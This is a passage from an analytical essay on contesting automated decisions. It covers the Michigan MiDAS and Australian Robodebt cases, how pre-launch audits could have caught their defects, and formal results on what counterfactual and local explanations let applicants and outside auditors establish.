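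MiDAS then generated a questionnaire asking whether he had intentionally given false information and why he believed he was entitled to benefits. Fixed if-then rules, which the agency called logic trees, turned his answers into a decision. If he didn't reply within 10 days online, or 14 by post, MiDAS recorded intentional fraud. It did the same if he chose "I needed the money" from the list of reasons, even if he had denied giving false information on purpose. Fraud under Michigan law requires an intentional misrepresentation, but the software could not determine intent.

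The penalty was two to four times the supposed overpayment, plus interest. If the person neither appealed nor paid, the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

Many people didn't find out in time to object. The agency posted questionnaires to online accounts and sent a generic email that didn't mention fraud. Since MiDAS looked back six years, it sent questionnaires to people who had long since stopped claiming benefits and had no reason to log in. When the post office returned letters as undeliverable, the agency kept using the same addresses. People who did receive the notices learned why the agency thought it had overpaid them, but not why it thought they had lied. They had 30 days to appeal, and the agency didn't mention that it could accept a late appeal for good cause.

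The Supreme Court of Michigan's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes what happened to two of them. One of them, Teddy Broe, missed the notices because the agency had sent them to an online account he no longer used. When he appealed in April 2015, the agency at first rejected the appeal as too late, and it took his tax refunds in May. It later reconsidered and decided in his favour.

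In December 2014 the state's unemployment agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman, who appealed on time. The state's hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. The agency did not review the information he had sent until September 2015, when it declared its own findings void and returned the money. The number of appeals waiting for a judge had peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

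A lawsuit that claimants filed in April 2015 and several later official reviews brought the problems to light. The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions that August. In November, the US Department of Labor found that the agency had been deciding that people had lied without having an employee assess their credibility, sometimes using estimated wages. Michigan's Auditor General concluded in 2016 that the agency needed to improve how it gave people the facts and reasoning behind an accusation.

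The agency then reviewed its old decisions, which gave Michigan a count of errors across a large set of decisions rather than only among people who appealed. Most such cases lack this count. The Associated Press (2017) reported an error rate of 93 per cent for decisions the computer had made, and Dale (2023), the agency's director, later cited the same figure. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases in which staff had some involvement and overturned 6,872 of them, or 47.5 per cent. In 72 per cent of those reversals, the agency had averaged the person's wages.

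A reversal means that the agency had not established fraud. It doesn't prove that the person was entitled to every payment. Reviewers also overturned all the decisions that relied on a failure to reply. Still, they reversed nearly half of the decisions with human involvement, so that involvement can't have been much of a safeguard.

Lawson's account suggests why. Employees could make the fraud decision themselves, but they used the same logic trees as the software. In other cases, an employee might only have recorded that no reply had arrived. Automation also removed staff judgement that might have caught the errors. A contractor had recommended it partly to "reverse the Agency culture", because it thought staff were too reluctant to find people guilty of fraud.

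It is unclear how many decisions were automatic. The agency announced in 2017 that it had reviewed more than 20,000 cases that the computer had decided. In the federal litigation, it estimated that only about 14.8 per cent of fraud decisions from the period might fit the claimants' description of automatic ones, while the claimants wanted to represent everyone with a MiDAS fraud decision, about 67,000 people. Automatic decisions are hard to count partly because each case went through several stages, and either a person or the software could complete most of them. MiDAS logged who had completed each stage, recording the software as "batch". An auditor could use a log like that to check whether an employee worked on a case, but not whether the employee thought about the decision.

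Remedies came slowly in Michigan. In a 2017 agreement, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency committed itself to practices it had adopted after ending automatic decisions, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The state's Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that people could claim damages for the violation of their constitutional rights, and three months later the state announced a $20 million settlement (State of Michigan, 2022). A court approved the settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*), more than eight years after the agency had switched off automatic decisions. Claimants who sued the agency's supervisors in federal court lost because the procedures had not violated any "clearly established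 law", according to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, was meant to recover benefits overpaid by Centrelink, the government's benefits service. Murphy (2021) explains in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* that the system took a person's employment income from tax records and divided it equally among the fortnights in the period. It then compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight, and treated a higher average as a sign of overpayment.

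The average equals a person's actual income in each fortnight only if that income is constant. Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Her average over 26 fortnights is A$500. If each dollar of income reduces her benefit by 50 cents, the system calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by A$250 a fortnight, or A$3,250 in total, although she owes nothing. (The amounts and the 50-cent rule are invented for simplicity.) Many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work, so such cases were not rare.

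Centrelink first wrote to people that the tax office's information differed from what they had reported, and asked them to confirm or update it. If they didn't send enough evidence by the deadline, the system treated the averaged income as correct and their own reports as wrong. Centrelink then sent a second letter, which stated the debt and told them they could ask for a review.

The government therefore never had to prove the debt. Instead, the woman in the example had to disprove it, which could require payslips and bank statements from years earlier. Murphy notes that people often had great difficulty finding these. The woman's original reports to Centrelink were also evidence, and they were correct, but the system disregarded them once they conflicted with the average.

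Some people did appeal, but successful appeals helped only the people who brought them. By the end of May 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions, had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 cases. The government did not appeal to a court, which could have settled the question for everyone, and it kept using averaging for another two and a half years on people who had not appealed. A "credible second look" in Abiri's sense would have corrected the rule as well as the individual decisions.

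Australia's Robodebt scheme ended after Deanna Amato brought a test case in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government accepted that her debt was invalid. It had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It began refunding the money in 2020, and in 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement for a further A$112 million.

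About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action got nothing from that settlement, most of them because Centrelink had calculated their debts from payslips and other evidence they had provided. In these cases, the average had prompted an inquiry that found a real debt. Using averages to decide whom to ask might have been defensible, but Centrelink was wrong to treat the average as proof of a debt when people didn't answer.

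When Murphy approved the settlement in 2021, he saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, then released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never received in the litigation. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quotes the commission's finding that government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later mentioned neither the warning nor averaging, and stated falsely that the scheme wouldn't change how officials assessed income.

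Claimants used the documents to reopen the case and allege that officials had known the scheme was illegal or been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government settled before any court tried that allegation. In June 2026 Beach approved payments of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation, on top of the earlier A$112 million. The last payments are due in 2028. The five years between the two settlements are relevant to an auditor because even a court that could order disclosure had first judged the scheme on an incomplete file.

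### Where the challenges broke down

The table follows the six parts of a challenge from the loan example.

| Part of the challenge | Houston | Michigan | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Given | Often never reached the person | Automatic letters |
| Reasons | General description of the method | No grounds for the finding of intent | A mismatch with tax records |
| Access to the record | No access to the code or most of the data | Little of the evidence behind the accusation | People had to find their own old payslips |
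| Channel for review | Full hearing before dismissal | Appeal within 30 days, with a long backlog | Internal review, then a tribunal |
| Reviewer with power to reverse | Could not verify the score | Staff used the same rules as the software | Tribunal rejected averaging, but the agency kept using it |
| Remedy | Settlement limiting use of the scores | Refunds, and $20 million for about 3,000 people | Refunds, and up to A$660.5 million in two settlements |

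An opaque model was the main obstacle only in Houston, where the opacity came more from trade secrecy and missing data than from the mathematics. Secrecy was also central to the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet cases in Europe. In Michigan and Australia, anyone could have understood the calculation in a few minutes. People lost because they didn't know about the accusation, because the agency treated silence as proof against them, or because a successful appeal didn't change the method.

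A local explanation would have done little to help the woman with the A$3,250 debt. Centrelink could have told her, accurately, that she would have owed nothing if her tax record had shown no income. That counterfactual explanation would not have revealed that the system had spread six months of wages over a year. She needed to know about that assumption, and she needed Centrelink to bear the burden of justifying it.

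These cases can't show how often challenges fail. They reached courts and inquiries because something had gone badly wrong, so they leave out systems that correct their mistakes promptly. They are also more likely to involve the same error affecting many people. Murphy thought the Australian class action could not have gone ahead unless a law firm had agreed not to charge the claimants if they lost, and a firm is more likely to take that risk when one argument covers hundreds of thousands of people.

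In Michigan, by contrast, Lawson refused to let the claimants sue as a class, partly because MiDAS had not failed them all in the same way. A learned classifier that is wrong about five applicants in 100 may be wrong about each for a different reason, and the applicants may never find out about one another. The shortage of big court cases about these classifiers is therefore weak evidence that their decisions are easy to challenge.

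### What an audit before launch could have found

Most of the central defects were visible before anyone lost money, and an auditor wouldn't have needed advanced methods to find them.

An auditor with only query access to Michigan's MiDAS system could have exposed its worst rule. If the auditor had denied any intention to mislead on a test questionnaire and chosen "I needed the money", MiDAS would have recorded fraud. It would have done the same for a blank questionnaire. Testing the notices would have required going beyond the software, for example by sending letters to addresses known to be out of date and checking what the agency did when they came back. An audit of only the wage matching's accuracy would have missed both problems.

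In Australia, an auditor could have taken a few hundred past recipients with fortnightly payslips on file and calculated their debts twice, once from the payslips and once from the average. Comparing the results would have shown how often averaging produced a debt that the person did not owe. The Cabinet proposal would not have helped because it misdescribed the scheme. The government's lawyers had already identified the legal problem, so an auditor who obtained their advice would have had the main finding before starting.

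In Houston, an auditor could have asked the school district to recalculate one teacher's score, and the district would have had to admit that it couldn't. That would have shown that teachers had no way to contest a miscalculation, but not whether any scores were wrong.

An audit before launch could not have caught the Australian government's refusal to act on the tribunal's decisions, because those decisions came later. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the responsible agencies track significant tribunal rulings and report them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance decisions on social security. It also recommended giving independent experts access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and considering a public body with the power to monitor and audit those decisions. Services Australia,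 the agency that now runs Centrelink, says the government has accepted all the recommendations at least in principle.

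## Proofs about what an explanation lets a person establish

The Australian government could have explained its debt calculations accurately without helping anyone see what was wrong with them. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to work out how general that problem is. They mostly assume the explanation is true, though an outsider may find that hard to check, and ask what a person could prove with it.

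### How explanations are supposed to help

Wachter and colleagues made the original case for using counterfactual explanations to challenge decisions. European law lets a person correct inaccurate data, but as they read it in 2017, a deployer didn't have to say which data had affected the decision. Someone with tens of thousands of items on file might have to check them all. Given a counterfactual about income, that person can check the income data first, and the deployer can provide the counterfactual without revealing how the model works.

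They wanted deployers to give counterfactuals to anyone who asked, including people who had got the decision they wanted. They recommended offering several, because the counterfactual with the smallest change isn't always the most informative. They also saw that a deployer would have to calculate the counterfactuals when it made the decision or keep a copy of the model, since a later version might respond differently.

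Selbst and Barocas (2018) pointed out in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that the proposal's only example of a challenge concerns inaccurate data. A counterfactual helps an applicant less if the data are accurate but she thinks the model has drawn the wrong conclusion from them. She then needs some idea of how a good model would behave, and people usually get that from intuition.

Intuition can work very well for judging whether a pattern found by a model makes sense. Selbst and Barocas describe a medical model that had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Anyone who knows a little about asthma can see that this is suspect. The asthma patients really had done better, but only because they went to hospital sooner and got more urgent treatment there. If the model had instead linked survival to skin cancer, a doctor would not have known whether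 this was a fluke or a discovery. This is a serious weakness of relying on intuition, because machine learning is valuable largely for finding unexpected patterns. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to also document the choices behind a model, such as whether a lender chose to minimise defaults or maximise profit.

### Four levels of error

Freiesleben and colleagues express this pairing of explanation and intuition mathematically. They assume that the challenger's intuition is correct and work out what follows when an explanation conflicts with it.

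As before, x and x̃ are the applicant's true and recorded features, p and p̂ are the real and estimated probabilities of repayment, and τ is the threshold. Let d̂ be the lender's decision, d the decision that the real probability would justify, and y what the applicant would actually do. Two features are "nearby" if they are within a small distance ε of each other.

| Level | Condition | In the loan example |
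|---|---|---|
| Normatively contestable | d̂(x̃) ≠ y | The lender refused someone who would have repaid |
| Epistemically contestable | d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x) | The lender refused someone whose true features give her more than a 60 per cent chance of repaying |
| Somewhere contestable | d̂(z) ≠ d(z) for some z near x̃ | The lender would decide wrongly about somebody with a similar file |
| Somewhere inaccurate | p̂(z) ≠ p(z) for some z near x̃ | The model's estimate is off for somebody with a similar file |

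If the file is accurate, an epistemically contestable decision is also somewhere contestable, since the applicant belongs to her own neighbourhood. A wrong decision somewhere implies a wrong estimate somewhere. Neither inference works in reverse. This is a problem for explanations because nearly every learned model gets some estimate slightly wrong in the neighbourhood of any given person, so a lender could admit such an error and still have no reason to reconsider.

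### What a clash with intuition proves

Suppose the applicant learns from a counterfactual explanation that the lender would have approved her at a ratio of 44 per cent instead of 45. She thinks two people this similar should get the same decision. If she is right, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but it could be the approval at 44 per cent, in which case the lender should have refused at both ratios.

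Freiesleben and colleagues construct a case where this happens. Applicants differ on a single feature between 0 and 1, which equals their real chance of repaying, and the approval threshold is 0.5. The model's estimate rises twice as fast as it should, reaches 1 at the midpoint and then falls back to 0, so the model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. It correctly refuses a person at 0.2 and mistakenly approves her neighbour at 0.26. (The paper uses a neighbour at 0.25, who falls exactly on the threshold and would not be approved.) Her counterfactual therefore exposes a real error, but one that favours the neighbour.

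Her intuition also can't hold everywhere, because any threshold separates some almost identical applicants, and a lender that had to treat all near neighbours alike would end up treating everyone alike. She would need to show that the right boundary doesn't run between 44 and 45 per cent, and the explanation gives her no evidence for that.

LIME can clash with another intuition, that a feature should push the score in a particular direction. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on a public dataset of 1,000 German borrowers. The model refused one applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a loan of 1,382. According to LIME, too, asking for more improved this person's chances, though most people would expect it to reduce them.

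LIME fits a line to the model, so a slope in the wrong direction could come from a poor fit rather than from the model. The theorem therefore requires the line's mean squared error to be smaller than the variance that the feature's own term contributes to the line. Suppose the real probability rises with the feature but the line falls. If the model is accurate nearby, its estimates must rise too. But no rising curve can fit a falling line more closely than the best flat line does, and the flat line's mean squared error is exactly that variance. If the error is smaller, the model must be wrong somewhere nearby.

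Even then, the decisions may all be right. In the artificial example, the model's estimates fall from nearly 1 to 0.6 as the feature goes from 0.5 to 0.7, when they should rise. They stay above 0.5, so the model correctly approves everyone in that range.

The German illustration does suggest that such clashes could be useful to an auditor. The model was a decision tree that had overfitted, meaning it had learned chance patterns in its training data. It classified 68 per cent of test cases correctly, but labelling every borrower a good risk would have been correct about 70 per cent of the time. The strange slope was a symptom of a model no lender should use. An auditor could investigate it, even though the applicant could not use it to prove that she deserved the loan.

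The third method, Anchors, comes from the inventors of LIME. An anchor is a rule that nearly always determines the model's output for cases similar to a given person's, such as "refuse if the ratio is above 43 per cent and the applicant has been in her job for less than two years". This rule can conflict with one the person believes is right, that certain facts are enough to justify approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the two rules overlap enough, the model decides at least one similar case wrongly.

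They understate what a challenger could show. If a correct rule about sufficient reasons covers the applicant, then refusing her was wrong, and she can prove it without an anchor. Their counterexample avoids this because the person in it falls outside the rule. This makes little difference in practice, since almost every such rule has exceptions. For instance, a high salary may not be enough if someone also has large debts.

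### Correcting the record

Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that can do better, the simplest of which is evidence that a feature value was wrong. If the applicant proves that her ratio is 38 per cent, and the model's decision changes when someone enters that figure, the original decision was epistemically contestable. The theorem assumes that the model decides correctly for everyone, which no learned model does, but its two-line proof only requires the model to decide correctly on her true features.

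With what-if access, she could enter 38 herself and learn whether the error had changed the decision before she looked for old loan statements.

Wachter and colleagues had already suggested a similar idea, "auditing APIs" through which people or auditors could request counterfactuals or calculate their own. They noted that their method fitted an earlier proposal by the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale to let consumers make hypothetical changes to their credit histories and see what happened.

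How a lender handles this kind of challenge is the easiest to audit. An auditor could take the appeals in which the lender accepted a correction, enter the corrected data into the version of the model that made each decision, and check whether the lender reversed every refusal whose new score passes the threshold.

### Equally good models that disagree

Predictive multiplicity gives a challenger less than it seems to. Suppose the lender trains 20 models on the same data by the same procedure, changing only choices that have no right answer, such as the random numbers that start the training. All 20 perform about equally well, but 7 of them approve the applicant and 13 refuse her. If she deserves approval, 13 are wrong. If she doesn't, 7 are wrong. Either way, a model drawn at random is wrong about her with a probability of at least 7/20, or 0.35. In general,

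P(d̂ ≠ d) ≥ min{P(d̂ = 1), P(d̂ = 0)},

where 1 means approval, 0 means refusal, and the probabilities come from drawing a model at random.

The bound describes the lender's procedure for producing models, so it doesn't show that this particular refusal has at least a 35 per cent chance of being wrong. If the correct decision is to refuse her, the procedure goes wrong 35 per cent of the time, but the model the lender used got it right. To put a probability on this refusal being wrong, she would need a separate estimate of how likely she was to deserve approval. The lender could even reply that most of the models agree with the refusal.

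Unanimity proves nothing either. If all 20 models refuse her, the bound is zero, and they could still all be making the same mistake.

The figure of 0.35 is also rough when it comes from only 20 models. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of models that would approve her runs from about 0.18 to 0.57. Freiesleben and colleagues show that the estimated bound is too low on average, but any single estimate could be too high or too low.

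The theorem has two further conditions. First, the file must be accurate. In the loan example it isn't, so all 20 models have assessed someone with a ratio of 45 per cent. Second, the lender's own model must be comparable to a random draw, and a lender with a good reason to think its model is better than the rest can deny that it is. Freiesleben and colleagues add that whoever assembles the comparison models should do so without consulting the person's file. Otherwise each side could pick models that suit it.

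They count multiplicity among the grounds that warrant reversing a decision, which seems too strong. A lender that reversed every refusal when 7 of its models favored approval and 13 favored refusal would be lending to people whom most of its models reject. It would also have to doubt every approval when seven models favored refusal. Disagreement is a better reason to review a decision carefully than to reverse it, and the review should preferably use information that none of the models used. If all the scores are close to the threshold, the applicant is a borderline case. If the scores are far apart, the models provide little information about people like her. Computer tests can measure how often either happens.

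### Facts the model never had

Overruling evidence, such as the applicant's contract for a better-paid job, can count against a refusal even if the file is accurate and all the models agree. Formally, adding the new fact raises her probability of repaying from below the threshold to above it.

Freiesleben and colleagues regard this as the closest anyone can usually get to showing that a decision was normatively wrong, because nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Applicants will still be unable to show some mistakes. For example, an applicant who would repay only because she will win the lottery next year has no evidence to submit.

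They defend the use of such evidence with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that people should base their beliefs on everything they know. They also offer a theorem that using the new evidence can't increase the expected number of normatively wrong decisions if the lender has the best possible probability estimates both with and without it.

The theorem is false as stated. The first step of its proof assumes that comparing the best estimates with the threshold produces the fewest possible mistakes. In general, that is true only when the threshold is 0.5, but the theorem allows other thresholds.

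A cautious lender might require a 90 per cent chance of repayment. If 200 applicants each have a 91 per cent chance, it approves them all and 18 default, so 9 per cent of its decisions are wrong. New evidence then splits the group into 100 people with an 89 per cent chance and 100 with a 93 per cent chance. The lender refuses the first 100, 89 of whom would have repaid, and approves the others, 7 of whom default. Now 96 of its 200 decisions are wrong, or 48 per cent.

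This does not require an extreme threshold either. With the 0.60 cutoff from the loan example, if a group at 0.61 splits evenly into subgroups at 0.59 and 0.63, the share of wrong decisions rises from 39 per cent to 48 per cent.

The total cost of the mistakes can't rise if the costs match the threshold. A lender that insists on a 90 per cent chance of repayment in effect treats a default as nine times as bad as turning away a good borrower. More generally, a threshold of τ gives a wrong approval a weight of τ and a wrong refusal a weight of 1 − τ. If each wrongly refused applicant costs one unit, the 18 defaults before the split cost 162. After the split, 89 wrong refusals and 7 defaults cost 89 + 63 = 152. This follows from the general result that free evidence never lowers expected utility, which Freiesleben and colleagues cite just before their own theorem.

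That result is about the lender's utility, though. Before the new evidence, none of the 200 applicants had a refusal to challenge. Afterwards, 89 people who would have repaid did not get a loan. A lender can therefore collect more data, make better decisions by its own standards, and leave many more people with good grounds for a challenge.

The applicant's own argument still holds, because an appeal against a refusal can only turn it into an approval. If her contract raises her real chance of repaying above a threshold of 0.5 or more, she is more likely to repay than not, so approving her is less likely to be a mistake than refusing her. The damage in the examples comes from evidence that turns approvals into refusals. At those thresholds, a lender that considers new evidence only from people it has refused, and assesses it accurately, therefore doesn't increase its expected number of wrong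 decisions. Accurate assessment is the hard part, since the lender's model has no input for the contract.

### Discrimination and other uses of a true counterfactual

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave ethical objections aside. Huang and Grote include them, which gives explanations a bigger role. They imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom the employer would have hired if he had been white. Kenji doesn't have to show that the model predicted badly, because the employer isn't allowed to use race even if it helps prediction. The counterfactual alone could therefore be enough to demand a review. The theorems about nearby errors don't count against this kind of challenge.

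Most cases need more than a counterfactual explanation. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a real applicant for low-skilled service jobs whose rejections led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. Behm had bipolar disorder. The counterfactual that a better test score would have got him an interview is essential to his case, but he must also show that his condition lowered the score and had no bearing on the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support this. Another applicant could receive the same counterfactual but have no such reports.

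Finding the right counterfactual can also take a lot of searching. An applicant who was refused an interview might still have been refused if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but have got one if she had been a white man. To rule out discrimination, someone has to check every combination of forbidden features. Even with only one alternative value each, five features give 31 combinations and ten give 1,023. Race can't be tested this way if the model has no field for it, although the model may still discriminate through a substitute such as a postcode.

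Counterfactuals can also help when a model is accurate in general but wrong about an unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun. It would not have done so if he weren't vegan. Linking veganism to fatigue is reasonable for most vegans, who may get too little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so this reasoning doesn't apply to him.

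In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, Yaojun's diagnosis is overruling evidence, and it justifies changing the prediction. The counterfactual only helped him see which of the many facts about his health was worth mentioning. On this reading, the two papers disagree less than they first appear to. An explanation can guide a person's search for evidence even when it can't settle the case. But the counterfactual helps Yaojun only if he already knows how diet, iron, fatigue and thalassaemia are connected.

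Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision, so Yaojun's hospital could have named his sleep or his exercise instead. A deployer that doesn't want a dispute can choose a counterfactual that is accurate but useless to a challenger. The philosophers Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call this "explanation hacking". Huang and Grote reply that people should be able to rely on any counterfactual that would have changed the decision, whether or not it is the closest one.

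Huang and Grote's remedy is to let people question the model repeatedly, with help from a case worker. The person picks the questions, so the deployer can't steer her away from an awkward answer. This resembles what-if access, but Freiesleben and colleagues want that mainly for testing corrected data, while Huang and Grote also want it for finding grounds to object. The case worker would know the model, the field and the outcomes of earlier challenges. Huang and Grote compare the case worker to a doctor whose patient has an unexplained headache. The doctor knows which habits to ask about, although the patient knows her habits best.

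The number of questions has to be limited, because someone who asks enough of them might reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. A person then has to decide whether to test her most likely suspicions first or spread her questions across different subjects. Huang and Grote offer this as a proposal and accept that cost, privacy or efficiency could count against it. An auditor could test it by planting known errors in test files and counting how many a case worker finds within the limit.

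### Whether people have a right to an explanation

All this help costs money, and some philosophers doubt that deployers owe it to anyone. Munch and Bjerring (2025) overstate the agreement when they write, in *Can large language models help solve the cost problem*, that a consensus now supports a moral right to have high-stakes automated decisions explained. The best-known defence of this right is Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022). Huang and Grote describe it as resting on people's interest in informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to speak up for themselves knowing how decisions about them work.

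Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts that explanations would be good to have, but holds that people have a right to them only if the benefit justifies the burden of providing them. Taylor argues that a worthwhile explanation must identify facts that made a difference to the decision, and must help people judge its fairness, pursue their own goals or assess its wider social effects. Opaque systems may be unable to provide such explanations. In a passage quoted on downes.ca, a commentator's website, Taylor adds that asking a system for reasons treats it as a rational being, and compares this to asking a cloud why it rained. Taylor would instead judge automated systems by their outcomes.

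In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) distinguish several meanings of a "right to an explanation" and argue that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. According to a summary by the research network MINT, they find that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Huang and Grote also report a related complaint, that such a right holds machines to a higher standard of transparency than businesses and public bodies normally meet.

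In a 2025 paper, Grote and Norbert Paulo had argued that laypeople generally lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret explanations of algorithms. They preferred to have independent institutions establish that a model is safe, much as they do for medicines.

Judging a system by its outcomes can't replace individual challenges, because a good overall record doesn't show whether a particular refusal was right. Huang and Grote object that the sceptics' alternatives leave out people's ability to act on their own behalf.

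The comparison with the cloud also leaves out what a challenger usually needs. The loan applicant needs her file, a new score based on the correct ratio, and an employee who will act on the result. She doesn't have to know the model's reasons, if it has any. She can still sensibly ask the lender for reasons, because people there chose the model and the threshold.

Some demands of this kind don't hold machines to a higher standard than people. The European right to see one's data and the American right to reasons for a credit refusal also cover human decisions. What-if access is a new demand, but running another set of figures through an existing model takes little computing unless people do it thousands of times.

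The sceptics' objections about knowledge and cost are stronger. Counterfactuals seemed to answer both, because they cost little to compute and are easy to understand. Children learn to reason counterfactually at some point between the ages of five and twelve. But Huang and Grote concede that recognising which counterfactual matters often takes legal, statistical or medical expertise, and paying case workers brings back much of the cost. Munch and Bjerring consider whether language models could reduce that cost.

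*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) recommends getting round the problem by avoiding systems that largely replace human decision-making and leave people to check the outputs. An opaque model could still assist with high-risk decisions, as long as a human can explain the decision itself. A deployer that followed this advice would lose much of the saving that makes automation attractive, and an auditor would have to check whether the human's explanation was the real basis for the decision.

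## Proofs about what an outside auditor can check

The proofs so far assume that the lender's explanation is true. An outside auditor has to check that, and the lender may not want to help. Computer scientists have worked out how much data the check takes, and the amount depends heavily on whether the auditor can choose which cases to test.

### The deployer's freedom to choose an explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A company that sells software for detecting skin cancer wants the doctors who use it to get helpful explanations. A bank that refuses a loan has an incentive to give an explanation that is hard to contest.

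Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for its output. This makes the conflict more serious, because an auditor cannot insist on one correct explanation. Each explanation method summarises the model's behaviour differently, and a lender can pick a convenient summary without saying anything false.

They measured this freedom on several public datasets. In one experiment, four methods explained the same model's prediction about the same person in Adult, a dataset for predicting incomes. One method, SHAP, takes the gap between the person's score and the average score and divides it among the features. It gave a lot of weight to the first of the 12 features, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the most weight to the ninth. The methods measure different things, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. Bordt and colleagues' point is that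 nothing stops a lender from using whichever it prefers.

Counterfactuals leave even more choice. In a dataset of German borrowers with 20 features each, every person had more than 100 different counterfactuals.

The lender also chooses the model, and that choice can affect the explanation. On a diabetes dataset, two models of different types agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a person who received the same prediction from both. For a typical person in the German data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked under one model also worked under another.

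Their result on breast cancer data should worry an auditor most. The SHAP explanations from a model with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same model trained on random labels. An explanation can therefore look reasonable even if the model has learned nothing.

These experiments are illustrations, and several concern a single person. They show how much freedom a deployer has, but not how often deployers exploit it. Other researchers have shown that a deployer can also manipulate explanations to make a model look harmless.

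Bordt and colleagues conclude that an auditor who can query the model should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. For instance, the auditor can check whether a lender treats women worse by changing the recorded sex on some files and seeing whether the decisions change. That is good advice for an audit of discrimination, but in an audit of contestability the explanation matters too, because the lender owes it to the applicant. The EU's Court of Justice has held that the explanation must describe the procedure the company actually applied, so someone has to compare the explanation with the model.

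### What it means for an explanation to fit the model

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how much data this comparison takes. It treats a local explanation as a region R around a person and a simple rule g that should match the model f throughout R. For an anchor, such as the earlier rule about a debt ratio above 43 per cent and less than two years in the job, R is everyone who meets both conditions, and g is "refuse". For LIME and similar methods, R is a small neighbourhood around the person, and g is a linear rule.

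The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong answer:

L = Pr[g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ ∈ R],

where x′ is a person drawn at random from the population. If the lender approves 4 of every 100 applicants who meet the two conditions, the loss is 0.04. The auditor sets a limit γ, such as 0.1, and tries to estimate what share of the lender's explanations exceed it.

A low loss is easy to achieve if the region is tiny. An explanation that covers only the applicant herself is never wrong, but she learns from it only that the lender refused her. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore also measure the share of the population in each region. They call the smallest such share the locality, λ. If λ is one in a million, at least one person's explanation covers only one person in a million.

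Their auditor receives a random sample of people, with the decision and explanation for each, and can't ask about anyone else. Refused applicants who pooled their letters would be in a similar but worse position, because they wouldn't be a random sample.

### How many random cases an auditor needs

The auditor must test an explanation on other people who fall in its region, and one person per region isn't enough. Suppose every explanation from lender A is wrong for 10 per cent of the people it covers. At lender B, half the explanations are never wrong and the other half are wrong for 20 per cent. If the limit is 15 per cent, all of A's explanations pass and half of B's fail. But an auditor who tests each explanation on one person will find mismatches in 10 per cent of tests at both lenders.

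Testing each explanation on two people would reveal a difference between A and B, because both tests would fail 1 per cent of the time at A and 2 per cent at B. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct harder pairs of cases, which look identical until the auditor has seen many people from the same region. A more precise estimate requires more people.

Let ε be the imprecision that the auditor will accept. They prove that for any method of auditing, some model and set of explanations will give the auditor at least a one-in-three chance of a wrong answer unless the number of cases exceeds

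c / (ε λ^(1 − c′ε)),

where c and c′ are constants. When ε is small, this grows roughly as 1/λ. They also describe a method that succeeds with about 1/ε² + 1/(λγ²ε²) cases, ignoring logarithms, which again grows as 1/λ. If the regions become ten times smaller, the auditor needs roughly ten times as much data.

The regions can become very small when a model uses many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg imagine people as points on three nested spheres of almost the same size. The model approves everyone on the inner and outer spheres and refuses everyone on the middle one. An explanation consists of a ball containing the person and a flat cut that is supposed to separate approvals from refusals within the ball. In a large ball, the spheres curve too much for a flat cut to separate them. A flat cut can work in a small enough ball, but that ball contains hardly anyone.

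For a person on the outer sphere, the explanation is provably either wrong for at least a sixth of the people it covers or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With five features, that limit is 1 person in 81. With 20 features, it is about 1 in 1.16 billion, so an auditor who draws people at random would need more than a billion cases to expect even one that the explanation covers.

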